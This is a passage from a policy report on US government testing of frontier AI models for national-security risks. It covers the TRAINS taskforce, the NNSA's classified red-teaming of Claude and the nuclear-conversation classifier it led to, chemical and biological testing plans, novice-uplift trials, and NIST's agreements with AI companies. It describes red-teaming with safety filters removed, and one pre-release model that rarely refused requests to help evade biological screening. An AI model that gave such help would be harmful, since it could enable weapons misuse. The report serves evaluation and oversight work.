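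The idea of shared testing had support on Trump's side of politics. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* lists coordinating classified threat assessments across agencies as a task that only the federal government can do.

On 4 May 2026 NIST added a note to its 2024 announcement saying that TRAINS had "continued to expand" under CAISI and included participants from more than ten agencies. NIST did not name the new agencies. The original headline names six bodies: Commerce, Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, the NSA and NIH. Adding CISA and the Chief Digital and AI Office makes eight, so the taskforce may have gained as few as three. The word "participants" is looser than "members" and could include an official who only attends meetings.

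A month later Trump rescinded NSM-25, the memorandum NIST had cited as the reason for the taskforce. Agencies can keep meeting without a presidential order, so this would not automatically end TRAINS, but they lost one reason to attend. The figure of more than ten dates from before the rescission.

### Public traces of its work

The two announcements of November 2024 describe the taskforce's membership and plans. The next record dates from 27 December, when Pacific Northwest National Laboratory named its two representatives (PNNL, 2024). Jessica Baweja, a research psychologist, led a group on AI literacy, and Nathan Hodas led the laboratory's investment in generative AI. Baweja saw the taskforce as a chance for safety experts to evaluate models before deployment, and Hodas hoped to learn which safeguards new AI might need.

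They spoke five weeks after the taskforce began and described work they expected to do, so their remarks, too, are evidence of membership but not of a test. Their job titles suggest that the laboratory sent AI specialists rather than weapons specialists. The other nine laboratories may have chosen differently.

The best evidence that the taskforce is active comes from NIST's May 2026 announcement about Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. In it, NIST said that evaluators from across government "may participate in evaluations and regularly provide feedback" through the taskforce. This is evidence that evaluators give advice, because NIST states the feedback as fact, but it mentions their participation in evaluations only as a possibility.

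NIST did not say whether the feedback was on draft questions, where it could greatly improve a test, or on a finished report, where it might change nothing. The announcement also mentions more than 40 completed evaluations but does not connect the taskforce with any of them. It describes TRAINS as "a group of interagency experts", a more modest description than NIST's 2024 promise of joint assessments and red-teaming.

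Some press accounts claimed more about TRAINS than NIST had. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, a newsletter article on the website of the education company DeepLearning.AI, said that TRAINS itself would evaluate the companies' models and was "designed for rapid response". NIST had said that it drafted the agreements so that it could respond quickly to progress in AI, but it had not said anything similar about the taskforce. The newsletter probably confused the taskforce with the agreements.

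Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) reported that the models "will be tested in classified environments", but NIST had said only that the agreements "support" such testing. Neither article is evidence that the taskforce has tested anything.

Taskforce members have also tested AI models for other purposes. Los Alamos National Laboratory described "AI jam sessions" in which hundreds of scientists at nine national laboratories, eight of which belonged to TRAINS, tried out the latest models on the same day. The sessions were meant to find out how useful the models are for science, and Los Alamos did not present them as taskforce work. However, the sessions do show that the laboratories can quickly gather many experts to test a new model.

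DualChem, a chemistry benchmark that Scale published in October 2026, is closer to what NIST promised. It is meant to help government agencies judge the risks of AI models in chemistry. But FedScoop attributed it to Scale's partnership with the centre, so it does not count as the taskforce's work without evidence that TRAINS members helped to make it.

### Whether secrecy explains the silence

Public evidence therefore shows that agencies have joined the taskforce and given some advice, but not that it has tested a model. It may well have done more without disclosing it, since its members handle information they cannot publish, and companies that lend the government unreleased models usually want that kept quiet. Even valuable advice leaves little public record. If an NSA officer tells CAISI over the phone that a cyber test is too easy, and CAISI makes it harder, the public sees at most a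 better test. Continued attendance is also some evidence that the meetings are useful, since busy agencies tend to stop sending people to useless ones, although an agency might attend just to hear about new models.

In June 2026, CAISI was reportedly ordered to stop publishing its findings. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* described the order as a pause while agencies carried out Trump's executive order. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) found that the White House had not released the voluntary testing framework it completed in August. Outsiders can therefore infer very little from the lack of news about TRAINS after June.

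The silence before June is harder to explain, because the centre could publish for more than eighteen months and released detailed findings on Chinese models in that time. An agency can often confirm that a test took place without revealing the questions, answers and results that secrecy usually protects. NIST did this when it said how many evaluations it had completed and that some were of unreleased models. It could also have said how many of the evaluations involved other agencies. Some of the promised work, such as new evaluation methods, need not have been secret.

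Treating silence as a sign of secret success would also make it impossible to tell a productive taskforce from an idle one. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects to accepting high-stakes AI outputs entirely on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence". It is reasonable to hold the bodies that test AI to the same standard. Simple evidence would be enough. A developer could confirm that the taskforce had tested its model, or a member agency could tell Congress how many joint tests it had taken part in. Until then, the fair course is to credit the taskforce with regular advice of unknown quality and to treat the joint tests as promised but unconfirmed.

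One episode in 2026 suggests that even the coordination was weak. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos, a model able to carry out large cyberattacks mostly by itself, the White House "hastily stood up an interagency task force", according to IFP. CISA, a founding member of TRAINS, still had no access to the model weeks later. CISA may have wanted Mythos to help defend infrastructure rather than to test it, and NIST had never promised that TRAINS would give its members access to models. But the White House set up another group even though TRAINS already brought together the main cyber agencies under a chair with contacts at the AI companies.

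## Nuclear testing by the NNSA

The best-documented case of classified testing is the NNSA's red-teaming of Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models. It began in April 2024, seven months before AISI announced TRAINS, and examined whether the models could help someone develop a nuclear weapon. The testers worked in a cloud computing system approved for Top Secret information. The NNSA and Anthropic then built a tool that looks for requests for such help in Claude's conversations. Anthropic announced the tool in August 2025. The two worked together directly, and there is no public sign that NIST took part.

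### Why neither a company nor NIST can test alone

The Atomic Energy Act makes it a crime to give Restricted Data to someone without clearance for it if the giver intends the disclosure to harm the United States or help a foreign country, or has reason to believe it will. Government employees and contractors commit an offence if they knowingly give it to an unauthorised person, whatever their intent.

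These rules make it almost impossible for a company to judge the results of its own tests. Suppose an engineer at an AI company asks a model how to correct a faulty weapon design and gets a confident answer. The engineer cannot tell whether the answer is right, and a weapons physicist who confirms it to someone without clearance has probably disclosed Restricted Data. If the answer is right, the company may also be storing nuclear secrets on an ordinary server without knowing it. Hiring retired weapons scientists would not help much, because they must still keep the secrets they learned and could not type them into the company's computers.

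The courts have never settled how far the law applies to ideas that people work out from public sources. For about six months in 1979, the government stopped *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, although the writer said he had relied on public information and interviews. The government dropped the case after another publication printed similar material. A model that pieces together an answer from published physics raises much the same problem, and a cautious company would leave that problem to the Department of Energy.

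NIST cannot mark such a test alone either, since it depends on Energy for both the physicists and the clearances.

Outside experts have run into the same difficulty. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, based *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* on workshops it held in 2025. The paper describes how secrecy makes it hard for developers to decide what to test for, or how bad a result must be to count as dangerous. The Forum's own research avoided weapon design and looked at the protection of civilian nuclear plants and materials.

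### From Anthropic to a Top Secret cloud

The NNSA first tested Claude 3 Sonnet and later Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*, which made the project public in November 2024. Anthropic prepared the model for government use through its existing partnership with Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business. Amazon already ran data centres for Top Secret work that had no connection to the public internet, so a copy of Claude could run there without sending the testers' questions back to Anthropic. Anthropic believed that nobody had used a frontier model in a Top Secret environment before.

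Approval for Top Secret intelligence does not automatically cover Restricted Data, so the Department of Energy presumably had to either approve the system for Restricted Data too or keep the most sensitive questions out of it. Neither Anthropic nor the NNSA has said which the department did.

NNSA staff did the red-teaming themselves. Wendin Smith, the official who spoke for the agency, was responsible for counterterrorism and counterproliferation. This suggests that the testers study how a terrorist group or another country might get a bomb, rather than maintain American warheads. The NNSA has not published how many people took part or how many questions they asked.

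It is also unclear whether the NNSA tested Claude with its safeguards removed. For its own biological tests, Anthropic uses, where it can, a "helpful-only" version that does not refuse harmful requests. A tester whose request is refused learns little about what the model knows. If the NNSA had only the public version, its results could understate the danger from a user who gets around the refusals.

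The NNSA shares "only high-level metrics and guidance" with Anthropic, according to the May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, the company's report on how it tested those models. Anthropic does not run its own tests for nuclear risks, so most of what it knows about this risk in its models comes from those summaries. The questions, the model's answers and the detailed findings stayed secret. In 2024 Anthropic planned to share its findings with scientific laboratories and other organisations so that they could run their own tests, but by May 2025 its stated practice was not to publish the results.

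Anthropic gives two starting dates for the partnership, February 2024 in the system card and April 2024 in its later announcement. Perhaps the parties reached an agreement in February and began testing in April.

Claude 3 Sonnet had been on sale since March 2024, so its test was not a pre-deployment evaluation. Anthropic's strongest model at the time was Claude 3 Opus. Testing Sonnet made sense for a pilot, which was mainly meant to show whether the arrangement works, but it is weak evidence that the NNSA could test a new model before its release. The red-teaming also lasted about a year, while Biden's October 2024 memorandum gave the agency 30 days to finish a first evaluation once it had a model.

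Axios reported that the pilot would run through February 2025 and doubted whether such partnerships would survive the change of president. This one lasted at least until August 2025, when Anthropic described a year of red-teaming and said it was still working with the NNSA on evaluations. Smith confirmed in 2024 that the NNSA was involved, but nearly all the detail comes from Anthropic.

### The classifier

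After the year of red-teaming, Anthropic and the NNSA built a *classifier*, an AI system that sorts text into categories. This one labels conversations about nuclear subjects as concerning or benign. It has to distinguish someone developing a weapon from a student of reactor engineering, a doctor who works with radiation or a person discussing arms control.

Each side had information it could not share. The NNSA could not show Anthropic the secrets that make a question dangerous, and Anthropic wanted to protect its users' conversations. They got round this in several steps:

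1. The NNSA drew on its red-teaming to write a list of signs that a conversation may concern weapons development, and kept the list at a level of secrecy that Anthropic's staff could see.
2. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier.
3. Starting from examples that the NNSA supplied, Anthropic generated synthetic prompts, some harmful and some benign. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the number at more than 300.
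4. Anthropic ran the prompts through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked the labels.
5. Anthropic adjusted the classifier and repeated the test.

Giving Anthropic a list of signs that worried the NNSA is a practical way to use secret knowledge without handing it over, because the company never needed to know why a particular sign was on the list. But this also means Anthropic cannot fully understand the list, so its engineers may not notice when a new kind of question falls outside it.

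In the preliminary test, Anthropic found that the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and wrongly flagged none of the benign ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* notes that the classifier passed the other 5.2% of the harmful prompts as benign.

### What the error rates mean

The classifier's only mistakes were harmful prompts it missed. These made up 3.8% of all prompts and 5.2% of the harmful ones, so about 73% of the prompts were harmful (3.8 divided by 5.2). In a test of 300 prompts, that would be about 220 harmful and 80 benign, with 11 misses.

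Real conversations are very different, because hardly anyone who talks to a chatbot about nuclear subjects is building a bomb. An invented example shows why the false-alarm rate matters so much. Suppose that users have a million such conversations, of which 100 are harmful. The classifier would catch about 95 of the 100. The table shows how many harmless conversations it would also flag at three possible false-alarm rates.

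| Benign conversations wrongly flagged | Harmful conversations caught | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 0 | 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 95 | 1,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 100 | 95 | 10,000 | 1% |

Eighty benign prompts are too few to show which row is closest to the truth. A classifier that wrongly flags one benign conversation in 100 would still have about a 45% chance of flagging none of the 80. At one in 1,000, the chance would be about 92%. Anthropic's result of zero false alarms is therefore compatible with thousands of them in a million conversations.

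The overall accuracy of 96% is even less informative, because a useless classifier that labelled every conversation benign would be right 99.99% of the time in this example.

The estimate of five misses may also be too low. Anthropic seems to have used the NNSA's signs and examples both to build the classifier and to write the test, so the test prompts probably resembled what the classifier was designed to detect. A person trying to hide their purpose would word their prompts differently. But someone developing a weapon would need many conversations, and the classifier could flag any of them.

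The number of harmful conversations the classifier catches also depends on how much traffic it covers. When Anthropic announced the classifier, it was running on only "a percentage of Claude traffic", as an experiment, and the company did not give the figure. If it covered one conversation in ten, it would catch about nine or ten of the 100 harmful ones.

Early use confirmed that the false-alarm rate was above zero. When events in the Middle East led many people to talk about nuclear weapons, the classifier flagged some conversations that were only about the news. Anthropic has a second tool that reviews several flagged conversations together, and it correctly recognised these as harmless. The 1,000 false alarms in the table are manageable if another program can dismiss most of them.

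The classifier also caught harmful requests from Anthropic's own red-teamers, who did not know it was running. This is better evidence than the synthetic test because they had not written their prompts for this classifier, but they were professional testers using deliberately worrying prompts. Anthropic judged that the classifier worked well in real use but gave no error rates from real traffic and no example of a member of the public seeking help with a weapon.

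### Doubts about the nuclear threat

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, thinks the whole exercise may be pointless. The institute's *Anthropic Has a Plan*, a notice about an October 2025 WIRED magazine story, reports that Khlaaf, who has a background in nuclear safety, called Anthropic's promise "security theater". She thinks a model is only as good as its training data, so a classifier has nothing to protect if Claude never saw nuclear secrets.

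Chatbots can't be assumed to know how to build a bomb, but a model can be useful without having seen a secret document. It might explain published physics to someone who could not follow it alone, or combine facts from many sources into an answer that the government would consider secret. Only people who know the real answers can test whether Claude can do this. The NNSA did so, but its findings are not public. The decision to build a classifier afterwards suggests that somebody saw a reason for caution, though a company might build one just because it costs little.

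The Frontier Model Forum's experts see getting enough suitable nuclear material, more than knowing how to use it, as the main obstacle to building a bomb. On that view, money might be better spent on guarding nuclear plants and stores than on testing chatbots. Both can be done, though, and knowledge would matter a great deal if a group ever did steal the material. The Forum's experts also worry that AI could help people plan a theft or an attack on a nuclear plant. Anthropic describes the NNSA's list as covering weapons development, so a classifier built on that list might miss someone who asks about a plant's fences and guards.

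A chatbot also probably matters little to a government's weapons programme. A state that wants a bomb can hire physicists and spend years on the problem, and it would be foolish to type its questions into a service that an American company can monitor. It could instead download an open model and run it on its own computers, where Anthropic's classifier could not screen its questions.

A country with few experts might gain from a model that speeds up ordinary engineering, even if a country with an established programme would not. Anthropic treated substantial help to "moderately-resourced state programs" as a separate, higher level of danger, and in May 2025 it judged that its models were far from that level. That judgement covered all weapons of mass destruction, but almost all the evidence in the system card concerns biological risks. Models have also become much more capable since then.

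The sceptics are probably right that the chatbots of 2024 and 2025 made little difference to a serious state nuclear programme. This is a good reason not to be alarmed, but a weaker reason not to test, because someone needs to notice if that changes. NNSA staff are better placed to do so than anyone at an AI company or NIST.

### What NIST contributed

Anthropic's accounts of the nuclear work do not mention NIST. The May 2025 system card credits AISI and its British counterpart with analysing chemical risks, but for nuclear risks it names only the NNSA. The NNSA had also started four months before AISI signed its testing agreement with Anthropic in August 2024, which suggests that NIST was not needed.

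The NNSA therefore got access to a company's model without NIST's help, although negotiating such access was the main thing the Commerce Department later offered the Energy Department in their memorandum of understanding. This case is good evidence that the government can run classified tests of AI models for nuclear risks, but not that NIST used the NNSA's capacity to do so, since the NNSA was working on its own behalf.

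Results may still have reached AISI or its successor, CAISI. From October 2024 until June 2026, Biden's memorandum required agencies to share test results with the centre as far as secrecy allowed, but it is not publicly known whether the NNSA did. Anthropic may also have passed results on. It says that it gives its complete assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks to its outside red-teamers and pre-deployment evaluators. If AISI was one of them, it could have learned what the NNSA had told Anthropic, unless the NNSA objected. But Anthropic had only summaries, so AISI would not have seen the questions or answers that way.

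### Other companies' models

The published accounts of the NNSA's red-teaming cover only Claude, but Los Alamos National Laboratory, one of the NNSA's laboratories, says it worked with OpenAI on AI safety and assessed the reasoning of the company's o1 model. The laboratory does not say whether this work included questions about nuclear weapons.

Since August 2025, Los Alamos has also had OpenAI's models on its own classified supercomputer, Venado. The National Nuclear Security Administration's *NNSA's Los Alamos National Laboratory launches frontier AI models* (2025) reported that Venado, which is on a secure network, was running the company's latest reasoning models for national-security research. Los Alamos shares Venado with the two other nuclear weapons laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. This arrangement brought together weapons physicists, secret data and a frontier model,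 which are most of what a classified test requires. However, the stated purpose was research, and scientists using a model for research are not trying to find out how it might help an enemy.

Running models this way carries risks for the companies too. CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships* notes that the weapons systems sit on closed networks, but much of the supporting research does not. Foreign spies already want to steal unreleased models, and placing those models near nuclear research could let spies steal both in a single break-in. A company might reasonably hesitate to lend its newest model for a test.

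Anthropic wanted other developers to copy its classifier. It planned to share the method through the Frontier Model Forum, whose founders include Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and suggested that other developers could also work with the NNSA. It is unclear whether any did, or whether the NNSA has red-teamed models from Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon or xAI.

### The 2026 dispute with Anthropic

On 27 February 2026, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, as PBS NewsHour's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* (2026) reported. The company had refused to let the military use Claude without limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The dispute had nothing to do with nuclear testing, but the order made no public exception for it. Trump gave agencies six months, until late August, to phase the technology out.

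An NNSA spokesperson told Salem in March that the Department of Energy was "reviewing all existing contracts and uses of Anthropic technology". Red-teaming Claude requires running it, so the testing would probably count as a use unless officials exempted it. Neither the NNSA nor Anthropic appears to have announced the review's result. The testing may have stopped, continued under an exemption or resumed later.

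The classifier runs on Anthropic's own systems, so it did not depend on the outcome. Without the NNSA, however, no one with access to the secrets would tell the company when the list of warning signs needed to change.

Anthropic's later publications do not settle the matter. Its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview summarises the risks from autonomy and from chemical and biological weapons, but not from nuclear weapons. A year earlier, Anthropic had grouped all three types of weapon in a single threshold. The change could reflect the loss of the NNSA's help, but it is at least as likely to reflect Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its safety policy.

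## Chemical and biological testing across four agencies

The Department of Energy is the obvious agency to test AI models for nuclear risks, but no single agency is the obvious choice for chemical and biological risks. The Departments of Energy, Homeland Security and Defense and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) each have part of what a classified test needs, and NIST was to lead only the unclassified tests. President Biden's NSM-25 asked for a pilot project and a plan for classified tests, but neither has appeared publicly. The best-documented test by a government laboratory is a small unclassified study that Los Alamos ran with OpenAI.

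### Why no agency owned the risk

Much of the relevant science is public because biologists publish their methods so that other laboratories can repeat them. A method that helps make a vaccine may also help make a weapon. Biology has no legal equivalent of Restricted Data, the category that covers nuclear information, and the government can generally classify only information that it owns, produces or controls. A company can therefore hire virologists to grade a model's answers, which it could hardly do with weapons physicists.

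The government's secrets in this field are narrower. They include what intelligence agencies know about foreign programmes and terrorist plots, what the United States learned from the biological weapons programme it ended in 1969, and where its defences are weak. Several departments hold them. In 2024 the Army had laboratories in Maryland that studied dangerous germs and nerve agents to protect soldiers. The Department of Homeland Security ran two centres in the same state, one for biological and one for chemical threats, which studied what an attacker could do to civilians. The Department of Energy's laboratories also employed chemists and biologists, as did the NIH, but most of the NIH's work was open.

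Each of these agencies could reasonably claim part of the testing but would find it hard to do all of it alone. For example, the Army knows nerve agents well but has no particular reason to know what mistakes a beginner using a chatbot would make.

### What section 3.3(g) ordered

For cyber and nuclear risks, Biden told a named agency to develop a testing capability. For chemical and biological risks, the White House wrote a separate part of the memorandum, section 3.3(g), which began with a plan. Energy, Homeland Security and AISI had 210 days, until 22 May 2025, to write a roadmap for classified tests, consulting Defense and other agencies. It had to consider:

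- how many tests to run, how large they should be and which should come first
- how to stop anyone mistaking the tests for weapons development
- how to protect sensitive and classified information
- how to keep the testing going over time

Homeland Security also had a continuing duty to help the other agencies by judging whether a proposed test was feasible, interpreting the results and advising on ways to reduce the risk. Interpreting the results may be the hardest of these jobs. Suppose chemists at an Energy laboratory find that a model can correct a mistake in the production of a nerve agent. The finding is alarming if would-be attackers often make that mistake and cannot correct it themselves, but much less so if they usually fail earlier. An analyst who has studied real plots might know which is true, but a chemist probably would not.

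The duty had no deadline and gave Homeland Security no power to order or stop a test. Homeland Security could tell the Department of Energy that a test was pointless, but Energy could still run it.

The third task was Energy's pilot project, due within 270 days, by 21 July 2025. It was to provide "expertise, infrastructure, and facilities capable of conducting classified tests". Energy could have complied without testing any models, whereas the nuclear part of the memorandum required a first evaluation. The pilot was due only 60 days after the roadmap, so Energy would have had to start building before it knew what the roadmap contained.

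The rest of section 3.3(g) was mostly about defence against chemical and biological threats. The Departments of Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services (the NIH's parent), along with the National Science Foundation, were to support the use of AI for biosecurity, such as in tools that screen orders for synthetic DNA. White House offices had 540 days, until 17 April 2026, to write guidance on biological and chemical research done by computer. Health and Human Services was not one of the agencies assigned to write the roadmap, but those agencies could have consulted it as one of the "other relevant agencies".

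### Tests that could look like weapons work

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling germs and toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful or protective justification. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 bans chemical weapons but allows work on protection against them. Under both treaties, whether work is legal depends largely on its purpose, and a defensive laboratory may use much the same equipment and skills as an offensive one.

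A classified AI test can look like weapons development to outsiders, because government scientists ask a model how to make a weapon, correct its mistakes and keep the correct answers secret. Neither the Chemical Weapons Convention nor the Biological Weapons Convention bans knowledge as such, so a written test is probably well within the rules. Making something in a laboratory to check the model's answers would be closer to a violation. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors who could confirm that the work is defensive, and the government can't simply publish the work because it is classified.

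The United States has faced suspicion over its biological work before. In 1999 and 2000 the Defense Department built a small germ plant in Nevada from equipment anyone could buy, to learn whether terrorists could do the same unnoticed. The plant made only harmless bacteria, but when *The New York Times* revealed the project in 2001, some arms-control experts thought it came too close to what the treaty bans. In 2022 Russia accused the United States of military biological work at laboratories in Ukraine, which Washington denied. If a file of weapons questions with expert answers leaked, other countries could use it to support new accusations or to justify secret programmes of their own.

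Biden's text does not specify the safeguards. The obvious ones are a written defensive purpose, a legal review before each test and a rule against making whatever the model describes. The Departments of Defense and Homeland Security already reviewed their biodefence projects for compliance with the treaty, so the roadmap could reuse their procedures.

### What became of the roadmap and the pilot

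Biden did not intend the roadmap for the public, so the lack of a public copy is weak evidence that nobody wrote one. The pilot needed rooms, staff and probably money, so it should have left more evidence, although the Department of Energy could have set it up inside an existing secret programme. The department's *AI* page mentions only a coordinating role in this field, which would be a rather modest description if the department had a working pilot.

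When Trump rescinded NSM-25 in June 2026, he ended the orders for the roadmap and the pilot, along with Homeland Security's duty. The White House addressed the replacement to the secretaries of Energy and Homeland Security but not to the Secretary of Health and Human Services, who was a recipient in 2024.

### Los Alamos and OpenAI

Energy's laboratories could work with AI companies without the roadmap. In July 2024, three months before NSM-25, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2024) announced a joint study with OpenAI on whether AI helps people do biology in a real laboratory. Earlier tests, which used written tasks, had found GPT-4 mildly helpful with information about biological threats. The new study would use GPT-4o, which could process images and speech, so a volunteer could point a camera at the bench and ask what had gone wrong. OpenAI (2024) planned to include both experts and novices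 and to use safe tasks in place of dangerous ones.

The study that appeared 17 months later was smaller. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) recruited ten Los Alamos employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory. Five could use the internet and OpenAI's o1 model, and the other five could use only the internet. They had to get a common laboratory bacterium to make a precursor of insulin, which takes about three days. Each person had two attempts, and an expert briefly helped anyone who got stuck.

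| Result | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Finished all steps at the first attempt | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Finished all steps within two attempts | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Laboratory analysis confirmed the product | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

The AI group did better on every measure, but the numbers are small. If AI made no difference, a lead as large as the one at the first attempt would still occur by chance about a quarter of the time. Romero-Severson and colleagues acknowledged that the study was too small for statistical significance and that the task was too easy, since most people without AI eventually completed it. The expert help is also a problem, because a lone attacker would not have it.

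The study was more useful for its observations of people at work. In early trials, the version of ChatGPT that could see and speak kept telling volunteers to press a red button on machines that had none. The researchers concluded that instructions for particular equipment are a weak point, and that a developer might limit misuse by having a model refuse to give them. They also estimated that a laboratory study takes weeks to months, which is too long to repeat for every new model. They recommended running a few large studies to find out where AI actually helps, then turning the findings into cheap automated tests, which are the kind of tests a measurement agency ordinarily designs.

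However, there is no sign that NIST had any part in the study. Los Alamos paid for it from its own research fund, and OpenAI supplied the model and some technical advice. Los Alamos, which had the experts, dealt directly with OpenAI, as the NNSA had with Anthropic. The work was also unclassified, so it is not evidence that anyone carried out the tests Biden wanted.

### The NIH and the centre's own team

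The NIH's only documented role is its membership in the TRAINS taskforce. It has not announced contributing any tests, loaned staff or data. NIH biologists may have advised NIST informally, but there is no public evidence that they did more.

The Chem/Bio team at NIST's centre runs tests, builds benchmarks and works with experts in government, industry and outside testing groups to improve its methods, according to NIST. In late 2024, AISI asked the public how it should handle AI models built specially for chemistry and biology. In its *Response to AISI Chem-Bio AI Model RFI* (2024), the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security recommended a standard set of tests for dangerous abilities, methods to check that safeguards work, and tools to find highly sensitive biological data in a model's training material. SecureBio, another non-profit, briefed staff at NIST's centre on biological standards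 in 2025, according to its *2025 in Review*.

The centre also paid for outside help. In October 2025 the contractor Signature Science (2025) announced an agreement with CAISI to develop benchmarks for models' chemical and biological abilities. It was a basic ordering agreement, which sets the terms for later orders but does not commit the buyer to place any. The orders could total up to $3 million, nearly a third of the centre's yearly appropriation. NIST has not published how much it spent.

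Signature Science employs specialists in chemical and biological threats, and offers both red-teaming and laboratory studies with novices. In *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (2026), Stephen Turner, a biologist who worked there for many years, describes the firm's work as industry in name but done for the government. Some of its staff may therefore know things that a university biologist does not, but the announcement does not mention classified work. The centre would have had less reason to pay a contractor if its own partners had been lending it enough chemists and biologists.

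### What an unclassified test can measure

The largest public trial shows how much a test can do without secret information. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete a series of standard tasks that together represented the work of producing a virus. They randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' biological safety filters turned off, and 76 to use the internet alone.

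Four people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). The AI group did somewhat better on most individual tasks and got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success by about 1.4, but the plausible range was 0.7 to 2.6.

With so few successes, the main result cannot rule out a large effect. By the usual formula, a trial would need roughly 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate. Hong and colleagues had fewer than a third as many.

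The trial is also out of date. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the AI group's chats and notebooks for one of the tasks. They found that only 29 of the 77 people had reached the practical stage with a plan that could have worked, and 12 of those succeeded. Bad advice from the models therefore explains part of the low success rate. The 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes, so a new trial might well find that AI helps more.

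Cheaper tests involve no laboratory work. For *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the AI company Reflection had novices write a plan for making a dangerous virus, with help from either its own model or a rival's. Graders checked the plans against a list of 14 things a workable plan should contain. Such a test cannot show whether the novices could get the materials or carry out their plans.

The table compares an open trial, such as the one by Hong and colleagues, with a classified test. The last column is inferred because nobody has published a classified test of this kind.

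| Question | Open trial | Classified test |
|---|---|---|
| Does AI help beginners with ordinary laboratory work? | Yes, with enough participants | Poorly, because few beginners have clearances |
| Does success on the harmless task predict success with a real weapon? | No | Yes, if the experts know how real weapons were made |
| Is a model's answer about a real weapon correct? | Only where published work settles it | More often |
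| Would the answer help the groups that the government fears? | Mostly guesswork | Partly, if intelligence about them is good |
| Can other scientists repeat the test? | Yes | Only those with clearances |

Letting dozens of novices work with a real weapons agent would be unsafe and hard to defend under the treaties, so officials running a classified test would more likely use secret information to choose the harmless tasks and to mark written answers. They would learn more from this than from the trial about which steps matter, but less about whether ordinary people can perform them.

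### Whether public science is enough

There are strong reasons to rely on public science. A beginner's main obstacle is usually skill, which testers can measure with harmless materials. Attackers also learn mostly from the published literature, so tests based on it cover much of what they would ask. Open testing is also quick. In 2026, SecureBio received OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra three weeks before its release and reported its first findings in four days, according to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). With the outer layer of filters turned off, an early version rarely refused requests for help in evading biological screening. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused all such requests. The report does not mention any classified information.

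Secret files may also contain less than outsiders think. Participants at a 2026 workshop, summarised by CGSR (2026), a research centre at Lawrence Livermore, found no good explanation for why almost nobody has used biological weapons, although the technical barriers seem low. They were unsure whether adversaries' intentions were "secrets or mysteries", meaning whether anyone could find them out. If nobody can, a security clearance will not help a tester decide whom to worry about.

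However, public trials mostly study beginners, who may not be the users who pose the greatest risk. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who were using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*. A trained scientist already has the laboratory skills that a beginner lacks and might need help with only one difficult step. An open test would miss the danger if that step were secret or the testers did not know it was difficult. A model could also score badly on ordinary laboratory tasks and still be good at the one thing that stopped an earlier weapons programme.

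Public science is probably enough for most tests, but not for choosing all of them. Running every new model through a classified test would be slow and would mostly repeat what open testers had already found. It makes more sense for cleared experts to check the open tests from time to time and replace any tasks that do not reflect real threats. That would take far fewer resources than a new testing facility. A Homeland Security analyst could do part of it by reading the list of tasks and marking the ones that real attackers would never find difficult.

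## The tests NIST ran and its agreements with AI companies

In late 2024, experts from the NSA, the Department of Homeland Security, CISA and the NIH helped NIST's AISI evaluate OpenAI's o1 before its release. NIST has published other evaluations since, but none names a US agency that helped. NIST had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, but it has not said how many involved other agencies or secret information.

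### The 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI

On 29 August 2024, AISI announced two memoranda of understanding, one with Anthropic and one with OpenAI. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the agreements let AISI receive each company's major new models before and after their public release. AISI and the companies also planned joint research on how to measure and reduce the models' risks.

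A week earlier, NIST's director had signed the memorandum with the Department of Energy under which Commerce negotiates access to models for both departments. But the announcement of the company agreements does not mention Energy or any other US agency, perhaps because the Energy memorandum was still unannounced. It names only one partner, Britain's AI Safety Institute (UK AISI), which was to work with AISI on suggesting safety improvements to the companies, and it does not mention classified testing.

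### Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

AISI and UK AISI jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released on 22 October 2024, and OpenAI's o1, released on 5 December. Each institute ran its own tests, compared its findings with the other's and shared them with the company before the model's release. AISI relied mainly on public benchmarks, while UK AISI had developed many of its tasks privately.

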